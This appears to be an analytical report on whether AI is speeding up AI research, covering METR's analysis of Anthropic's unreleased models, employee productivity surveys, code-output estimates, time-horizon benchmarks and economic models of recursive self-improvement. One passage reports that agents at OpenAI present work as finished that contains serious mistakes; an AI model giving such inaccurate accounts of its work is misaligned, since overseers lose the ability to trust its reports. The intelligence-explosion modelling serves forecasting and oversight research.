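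The scores covered three recent models that Anthropic had not released, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

To compare models, METR used Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Few models have taken all the same tests, so the index relies on the tests they share. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their scores on B make it possible to compare the models, and then to compare the difficulty of A and C. The index uses a statistical method called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test that best fit all the scores. Anthropic's version included about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary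 of the method.

The next step is to plot each model's ability against its date and fit two straight lines, one before a break and one after it. The acceleration is the slope of the later line divided by the slope of the earlier one. For example, if models gained 10 points a year before the break and 19 after it, the acceleration would be 1.9.

METR's actual result was also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and the break in October 2025. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that AI gained about as much on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years up to October 2025.

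METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence it could not publish, is "around twice". Its plausible range, 1.3 to 3, is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for the index being a poor measure of progress. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, with different benchmarks and without certain models. Almost every version still gave about two, according to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours.

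METR's figure is higher than the acceleration of 1.7 that Anthropic had reported in its document for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, because METR included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz explains that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview appeared and no lasting change in speed. But the unreleased models kept improving quickly after that, so a single jump does not explain the pattern well.

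### How much of the increase is due to AI

More computing power, the obvious alternative explanation, does not easily account for the sudden change in speed. Anthropic certainly has more of it than a year ago, but its supply was already growing before October 2025, and steady growth would not explain a sudden change. METR is also confident that the growth of training compute did not speed up. This doesn't completely rule out computing power, because researchers also need it for experiments, and Tadepalli suspects that the extra supply helped there.

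Hiring, new data or a big discovery could also have raised the pace. Rodriguez says these might have started the acceleration, but they can't explain why it has lasted so long. A single discovery, for instance, would raise the scores of the next few models, but progress would then return to its old speed unless somebody made another.

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace is now 1.9 times the old one, an increase of 0.9. AI's share of that increase is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. Splitting the increase multiplicatively instead gives almost the same answer, since 1.9 to the power of 0.8 is 1.67.

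The result changes a lot with the two inputs:

| Total pace, compared with before | Pace due to AI if AI caused 50% of the increase | Pace due to AI if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (bottom of the confidence interval) | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (METR's main result) | 1.45 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 (top of the confidence interval) | 1.9 | 2.4 |

These figures are relative to the pace of research before October 2025, which already included some help from AI. The speed-up over research done entirely without AI would be somewhat larger.

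Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public report. The remaining evidence is mainly testimony from Anthropic's researchers and the timing of the acceleration. One researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Rodriguez adds that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

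The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the line bends. AI's share would have had to grow since then to reach 80% by October 2026. That is plausible, because the models improved and staff used them more, but outsiders can't check it from the published scores.

Staff told METR that the gains came mainly from AI assisting people. AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs of such work. The speed-up METR measured is therefore weak evidence of how fast research would go without people.

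### Why the true figure could be lower

Toby Ord accepts the scores but attributes part of the improvement to a one-off jump in ability. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring such a jump. If he allows for it, the later models improve only about 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3.

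His objection is reasonable, but too few models have come after Mythos for the published scores to settle it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part of the analysis that Anthropic left in. METR does say that the hidden evidence made it take the figure of two more seriously. The public evidence alone gives good reason to take Ord's figure of 1.4 seriously, but someone who trusts METR should probably stay closer to two.

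Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that starts behind can progress faster for a while without help from AI by copying methods that others have shown to work. METR found that the acceleration looks smaller when Anthropic is compared with other companies instead of with its own past. METR suggests that this may be because Anthropic was catching up, or because its rivals had tuned their models more closely to the tests.

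Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds some evidence for the catching-up explanation. Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch AI's public index, but in November their newest models were almost level. He sees "at least some chance" that the bend in Anthropic's line is an artefact of this catching up. Anthropic's progress should slow now that it has drawn level if catching up is the whole explanation, but not if AI is the main cause.

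The index mostly contains tasks that are easy to mark, and AI may have improved less at messier work. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But the index can also understate progress. AI's mathematics scores have not risen much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

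### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster.

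This is a dilemma, but Anthropic could probably publish some of the missing evidence without revealing much. For example, the public would learn more from a range for AI's contribution to each stage of the work than from a single guess, and Anthropic would not have to describe any method.

McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. The company's earlier statements had put the speed-up lower. Anthropic plans to have much stronger security and internal monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In April 2026 it said it was "well short" of this threshold. In August it said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, but METR analysed the company's private figures and arrived at 1.97. METR said that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration overall.

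Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share offering that it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic based this on the current pace and on what it expects from its next models. The April wording counted only a doubling caused by AI, and METR's figures imply that AI's effect is a factor of about 1.7. If Anthropic still uses that wording, it is claiming a larger effect than METR's published estimate.

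### What employees say about their own productivity

The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR called these answers very weak evidence. Employees put little effort into them, and a company doesn't speed up twelvefold just because individual employees do.

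People are also bad at estimating how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and some without. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Today's models are far better and programmers have more practice with them, so AI probably saves them time now. But the error in the trial was large enough to make such estimates unreliable.

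METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked about speed and value separately, because AI can encourage people to do quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in ten minutes instead of a day, but if the chart hardly matters to the project, the gain in value is small.

The median worker reported being three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. Their estimates may be more accurate because they remember the earlier trial, or they may be overcorrecting for it. METR also examined seven people who, in answer to two questions, had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. It could see the finished work of only two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

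Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in the survey, and those who answered may be unusually keen on AI. Still, the survey is a good reason to expect the true figure at Anthropic to be far below 12.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets Anthropic's earlier figure of 4 to mean that the company would be equally happy to give up AI if each employee could instead magically do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. It considers this very unlikely to be true.

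### Counting code

The amount of code that a company produces doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. (To merge code is to add it to the company's shared software.)

The amount of code produced per person is more informative than the share that AI writes. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, notes that AI was probably already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level. Output then rose to 5.8 times the old level, and later to 8 times. The share can't exceed 100%, so it soon levels off even while output keeps growing.

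Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also have to think, read results and talk to each other. Kwa assumes that they spent half their time on coding before AI, and uses a standard formula from economics:

research output = (code)^½ × (everything else)^½

If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, research output rises by the square root of 8, or 2.83.

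This formula assumes that coding can replace other work to a moderate extent. Kwa tested what happens if it replaces other work more easily or less easily, while keeping the total at eight times as much code:

| How easily coding replaces other work | Speed-up in coding itself | Share of time now spent on coding | Researcher's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not easily | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
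| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Very easily | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

In the top row, researchers need more thinking to make use of more code, so they spend less of their time coding. They can still produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster. In the bottom row, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough. The total hardly changes from row to row, but this is a coincidence. For moderate cases, the correction to the result is proportional to −ln M + (ln M)²/2, where M is the increase in code. That expression is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure of 8.

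Line for line, the new code may be less useful than the old. In METR's early-2025 trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very uncertain. If Anthropic's code has become equally wordy, its real output has grown about 4.4-fold rather than 8-fold. Kwa then adjusts for AI helping more with routine code than with important code, which lowers the estimated uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08.

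Some of the code may also have little value. Kwa says that people at METR now build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how the tasks in a project depend on each other. Given all this, he estimates researchers' uplift from coding agents alone at about 2.5. This is his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree.

### Comparing the estimates

To turn researchers' uplift into an effect on the whole company, where chips are also a limit, Kwa quotes a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt. In it, the overall speed-up from AI is the researchers' uplift to the power of 0.55. The same formula also works in reverse, which puts the estimates on a common scale:

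| Estimate | Researchers' uplift | Overall pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa, if AI writes wordier code | 1.84–2.08 | 1.4–1.5 |
| Kwa, central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, the part of the increase due to AI | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic staff, spring 2026 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 |

Kwa's central estimate and METR's are surprisingly close, given that one is based on lines of code and the other on test scores. But they cover different periods. Kwa compares spring 2026 with 2021 to 2024, while METR compares October 2026 with March 2024 to October 2025. The power of 0.55 is also only an estimate. So the match makes a figure between 1.4 and 2 more believable, but it doesn't confirm 1.7 exactly.

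If the October staff estimate were right, research would be going almost four times as fast as it would without AI, well above the top of METR's range. The help AI already gave before October 2025 might explain some of the difference, but most of it seems more likely to come from exaggeration.

### Research that AI leads

In September, Anthropic published another measure, an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, with people still supervising. The index is useful for tracking how much responsibility people are handing over, but Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index doesn't measure whether the research got better or faster.

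An AI assistant could also make every project much faster and still score zero because it led none of them. METR heard that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people.

OpenAI's evidence has similar limits. The "research intern" that it announced in September is a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) gives some of the figures behind the claim:

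- By mid-August the median researcher who used coding agents ran more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices. The heaviest tenth ran more than $7,000 worth.
- For every eight hours of human work, OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 workdays of work by agents. In June the agents had still done less than the people.
- Each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them than at any time since January 2025, when OpenAI began counting.

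The first two figures measure how much AI the researchers use, not what they get from it. An agent that spends a full workday on a failed idea adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. The number of experiments is closer to a measure of output, but OpenAI says researchers were also getting more computing power while it rose. Agents still rarely did high-level planning, which fits METR's finding that people still direct the work at Anthropic.

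On 17 November OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), its safety document for two new models. The stronger one, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the first released model that the company rated "High" for AI self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, the tests required the model to find out why real OpenAI experiments had failed, write faster programs for OpenAI's chips, and cut the time needed to train a small language model. It also had to improve an existing model through further training and build models for data-science competitions.

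Those are real parts of AI research, so the rating is good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can do useful research work, but it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI now makes progress. OpenAI publishes a version of the capabilities index, which might have shown a bend like Anthropic's. But Mowshowitz thinks it has too few data points to tell whether the new model is above the trend.

### What would settle it

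Better index data could settle most of the argument about the size of the acceleration. If OpenAI and Google published scores for their unreleased models on a shared set of tests, outsiders could see whether progress had sped up at all three companies or only at Anthropic. One company catching up could not explain an acceleration at all three. A few more models from Anthropic would also test Ord's reading, because one large training run should affect the later trend line less as that line gets longer.

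Finding the cause takes an experiment. Anthropic could randomly assign half its research teams to keep the newest internal model and the other half to use the one they had in October 2025. Every team would get the same number of chips. After several months, people who didn't know which team had produced which idea would test every idea in identical training runs and measure how much computing power it saved.

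If METR's figures are right, the teams with the old model should progress at about 60% of the others' speed, because the pace without AI's contribution to the increase would be 1.18 instead of 1.9. If new staff, new data or past discoveries caused the acceleration, both groups should progress about equally fast, because both would benefit from them.

No company is likely to slow half its research on purpose while competing with others. Staff might also refuse. Kwa reports that METR could not run a newer trial with programmers because they were so unwilling to work without AI. The teams would also share ideas, which would hide part of the difference. A less disruptive experiment would give each new internal model to randomly chosen teams as soon as it is ready and to the others a month later, then compare their results. A month is short for research, so any single comparison would be noisy,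 but Anthropic finished three such models between July and October and could combine the results.

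## Whether test results carry over to real work

Many forecasts that an automated AI researcher will arrive soon started from METR's time horizons, which measure AI's abilities by how long tasks take people. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours, however long the model itself takes. If AI did as well in a company's daily research as on METR's tests, it might manage month-long projects by 2027 or 2028. But the figures OpenAI and Google have published on their own work imply much shorter horizons.

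### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure. METR's current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a program to sort data into categories. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure:

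1. Software engineers attempt each task while METR times them, typically in about four attempts per task. METR averages the times of the successful attempts. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid timings, so it uses an expert's figure instead.
2. The AI attempts the same tasks several times, with the same instructions, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

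log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

A more capable model has a higher α, and a larger β means success falls faster as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

Claude Mythos Preview, which METR measured in spring 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. Taking 16 hours as exact, each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success:

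| Human time for the task | Chance that the AI succeeds |
|---|---|
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 67% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 33% |
| 64 hours | 20% |

The formula assumes that every doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. When Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption, they found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth in 2024 and early 2025 fell within this easier range. Later growth did not, so each doubling since then probably reflects more real improvement. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

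### The newest readings

The first four values below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the one for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 7 minutes |
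| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR later lowered some recent values by up to 20% after correcting a modelling error. This change is small compared with the uncertainty at the bottom of the table. To find where a model's success drops to half, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest tasks. METR also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and estimated how long the rest would take. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* therefore calls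 readings above 16 hours unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, the new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

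### How fast horizons double

In METR's data, the doubling time is 196 days (about seven months) since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023, and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of tasks affects these numbers. With METR's older task set, the doubling time was 165 days for models since 2023 and 109 days for models since 2024.

But other evidence also points to faster progress from 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April of that year. Around then, companies turned to reasoning models and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

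*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that such growth is temporary. Companies had been using little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that share very quickly. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total supply of chips. The author expected a return to seven-month doublings during 2026 or 2027. The 50% readings for Opus 4.6 and Mythos show no such slowdown, but they are too noisy to rule one out. A commenter noticed that 80% horizons had already returned to roughly their earlier pace after o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, while 50% horizons kept growing rapidly.

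### Extrapolating to a month of work

A working month is about 167 hours, so horizons would have to double 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours to a month. That would take about 14 months if they double every four months and about 24 months if they double every seven. If the count starts in spring 2026, AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027 at the faster rate or spring 2028 at the slower one.

The starting point matters as much as the doubling time:

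| Starting horizon for Mythos | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 4 months | Months to 167 hours, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, at 50% success | 14 | 24 |
| 8.5 hours, at 50% (bottom of the interval) | 17 | 30 |
| 55 hours, at 50% (top of the interval) | 6 | 11 |
| 4 hours, at 80% success | 22 | 38 |

All of these dates are based on a constant growth rate, which a shortage of chips could lower and AI's help with research could raise. They are also based on the assumption that month-long tasks differ from day-long ones only in length, but somebody who works on a project for a month has to decide what to try next, notice that an early choice was wrong, and perhaps change the goal.

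METR bases its human times on skilled people who are new to the particular task. An expert who works in that field every day might finish up to ten times faster, so a task METR rates at 16 hours could take that expert as little as an hour and a half.

METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's list of how its tasks differ from real work: a program can score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and few mistakes have serious consequences. He concludes that the chart is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because a model that can't do a tidy four-hour task is unlikely to manage a messy one. But a model that can do the tidy task may still fail at the messy one, so a long horizon on these tests is necessary for automated research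 but not sufficient.

### Figures from inside OpenAI and Google

The technology writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the difference in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He calculated that AI succeeds 80% of the time at tasks about 9 minutes long inside Google and 16 minutes long inside OpenAI. He had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Based on the companies' scores on the capabilities index, he would have expected the same success rate on tasks 41 times as long at Google and 33 times as long at OpenAI, or roughly six and nine hours.

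He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implied. This slow growth matters more to his case than the size of the gap. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, which would take 20 months if horizons doubled every four months, but if real-world horizons hardly grow, the gap may never close. Google published figures for only one period, so growth can be checked only for OpenAI.

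OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often agents complete research tasks without help:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A rough calculation shows why people can read these four numbers so differently. It places each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a doubling scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and draws METR's kind of curve through the two points for each month. The 50% horizon rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of five months, while the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of roughly 19 months.

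By one standard, then, real-world progress was nearly as fast as progress on METR's tests, but by the other it was very slow. The agents became much better at long tasks they had usually failed, but apparently not much more reliable on short ones. The commenter on *METR Time Horizons* had seen a similar split in the test data.

The 80% figures are the weaker part of this calculation because they extend the curve far below the shortest tasks in the table. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16. A lower success rate should not produce a longer horizon, so the method is probably unreliable this far below the tasks measured. Naam's estimate needs data on short tasks to be convincing.

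His critics also reply that METR's test-takers are newcomers to each task, while OpenAI's estimates presumably reflect how long its own researchers would take. If insiders are up to ten times as fast, a 33-fold gap could shrink to about threefold. The critics add that researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) reported that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. A four-hour task in October may therefore have been harder than one in March, in which case the success rates understate progress.

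The mix of tasks could distort the rates in the other direction. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If researchers gave agents more monitoring tasks, the average success rate would rise even if no model had improved. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle to plan experiments and that work they present as finished can contain serious mistakes.

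Naam has shown that nobody should read METR's chart as a measure of what AI can do unsupervised inside an AI company, but he hasn't shown that AI's usefulness there is growing slowly. AI can be useful without working alone. Help Net Security reports that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed earlier in the year. An agent that needs one correction in an eight-hour job still saves most of a day. This fits METR's finding that AI sped up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people.

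### Choosing and judging research

The case for early dates depends on AI eventually doing without such help, including in deciding what is worth investigating. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested this with unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much the same on one of the questions.

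Unpublished questions are a good test because the agents can't have learned the answers in training. But the study has only two cases, and authors may judge a result harshly if it differs from their own. The study gives better evidence that engineering and research are separate skills than it does about how often AI fails at research.

METR's November tasks support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and according to MIT Technology Review, its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed the new kind of task and said the failures didn't surprise him.

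Designing a test is close to an AI researcher's daily work, so this result is more relevant to forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher than another gain in coding would be. But it only covers AI at one point in time, and two years ago AI could not do most of METR's long coding tasks either.

### Whether machine learning will follow mathematics

Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now expects faster progress, partly because of AI's recent results in mathematics. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez mentions a problem that AI helped settle after 87 years.

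Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year before it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. (Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better.) Answers to questions that OpenAI's staff had long thought about then began to appear one after another. Pachocki thinks "such a sudden transformation is plausible in deep learning research too".

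Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts the story but is not sure that better prediction was the cause, since everything else about the models was improving too. OpenAI's scores support his doubt, because they barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the later model could do far more. Yudkowsky adds that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. So even if machine learning has a similar threshold, the measure can't be used to predict when models will reach it.

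In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Readers don't have to trust the AI's reasoning in those proofs, but someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the theorem in the paper. OpenAI warns that the results without a Lean proof may contain errors. It also claims to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. That claim can't yet have won the million-dollar prize, because the institute that awards it waits at least two years after publication.

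The two fields differ most in this kind of checking. An AI can write a thousand attempted proofs, and a computer can throw out the bad ones in minutes or hours. Testing a thousand ideas about how to train a model takes a thousand experiments on scarce chips. The results are noisy, so a small gain may be luck. A method that helps a small model may also do nothing for a large one.

Patel replies that AI companies have a number to improve and don't need to understand why it improved. That is a good reply for ideas that work on small models, so parts of AI research that need few chips, such as making programs run faster, could soon see progress like that in mathematics. The analogy with mathematics is weak for methods that can only be shown to work at large scale. A sudden rise in the quality of AI's ideas would still help there, because researchers would waste fewer experiments, but chips would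 limit how quickly anyone could find out which ideas were good.

### What customers pay

Revenue is an independent check on test results, since businesses are unlikely to keep buying a tool that fails at their work. In Patel's interview with Christiano, the two discussed why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.

In the AI Futures Project's pattern, revenue grows tenfold for every 15 index points, so a company whose models gained 30 points a year instead of 15 would multiply its revenue by a hundred each year instead of ten. Faster progress should therefore have sharply increased revenue growth. Growth slowed instead, which suggests either that each index point now adds less real usefulness or that something else is holding sales back.

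There are several possible explanations. Anthropic keeps its strongest models inside the company, and customers need time to reorganise their work around the ones they can buy. Chips are scarce, and a company that uses more of them for research has fewer left to serve customers. Price cuts can also hide growth in use. If demand were the problem, AI companies should have idle chips or be cutting prices to get them used, whereas if supply were the problem, they should be turning customers away.

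Inside OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at public prices, 62% more than in September. In separate questions, OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computing power and 40% of the staff. These trades were hypothetical, and the researchers don't pay for the AI they use. But if the answers are roughly sincere, AI may have become more valuable for AI research than for most other work. Slowing sales would then be good evidence against rapid automation of the economy but much weaker evidence against a superhuman AI researcher.

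### Tests that could decide it

A fixed set of real research tasks would resolve most of the dispute with Naam. OpenAI could set aside a few hundred from its own records, time its researchers on them, and give the same tasks to every new model. The set would need many short tasks, so that nobody had to guess the 80% horizon from success at longer ones. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes in October 2026, that horizon would reach about an hour by June 2027 if it doubled every four months, but only about 21 minutes if it doubled every 19 months.

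Testing research judgement would require a larger version of the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Agents and human teams could each work on fifty unpublished questions with the same number of chips, and experts who didn't know which papers came from AI could decide which to accept. If the experts accepted the agents' papers about as often as the human ones, it would be hard to argue that poor judgement will hold back automated research for another decade.

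## Whether self-improvement would accelerate, fade or be held back

I. J. Good thought that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. Better software lets a company run more AI researchers, and cleverer ones, but further improvements take more work as the easiest ones run out. Progress keeps speeding up only if the extra researchers outweigh the growing difficulty, and only if there are enough chips and electricity, and governments allow it.

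People use "recursive self-improvement" for different outcomes. In a METR note (2026), the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham say that some writers apply the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor without people, and calls this "not inevitable". In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps getting faster without more staff or chips.

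### A model of the loop

Suppose AI systems running on a fixed number of chips do all of a company's research. Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work the company gets from each chip, so doubling it doubles the number of AI researchers the company can run. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles.

For efficiency to double, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but twice as many researchers are doing it. If they lose nothing by working in parallel:

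time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.4, each doubling takes 1.64 times as much work as the last. Twice as many researchers finish it in 0.82 times as long, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long, so progress fades. If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones go like this:

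| Doubling | Months at r = 1.4 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 4.9 | 6 | 8.1 |
| 3rd | 4.0 | 6 | 10.9 |
| 4th | 3.3 | 6 | 14.6 |
| 5th | 2.7 | 6 | 19.7 |
| All five | 21 | 30 | 59 |

In practice, researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. This makes both the acceleration and the fading more gradual, but r = 1 is still the dividing line between them.

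At r = 1.4 the doublings shorten so quickly that an endless series of them would fit into 33 months. That can't happen, so one of the model's assumptions must fail before then. Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that growth can only become infinite if the time it takes to go around the self-improvement loop once rapidly approaches zero, and training a new model takes weeks or months. If no doubling could take less than two months, the acceleration at r = 1.4 would stop at the seventh doubling. Efficiency would then keep doubling every two months, which is a 64-fold improvement each year even without a true explosion.

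### What r might be

Researchers can estimate r by comparing the past growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to have roughly tripled each year, which would put r at about 1, the dividing line.

The growth of research effort comes from staff numbers and chips, which both grew about threefold a year. Estimates of software progress vary much more. Dividing each estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list by the same growth in effort gives a wide range for r:

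| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | First stage of training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | First stage of training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | First stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages | 2.1 |

The range runs from a quick fade to a sharp acceleration, so the historical record can't settle which would happen. The effort figure is uncertain too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year, and software progress is not, then r is lower than in the table.

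Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that automating AI research could set off an acceleration through software alone. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* judges this more likely than not once automation is complete, based on how quickly returns to research have diminished. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing partly on Eth and Davidson, find that past software research did not accelerate by itself. The two claims are compatible because people did that past research, and better software did not increase the number of human researchers.

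In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated about a 60% chance that the jump would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of AI progress here means a year at recent rates, from chips and software together, though all the progress in the jump would come from software.

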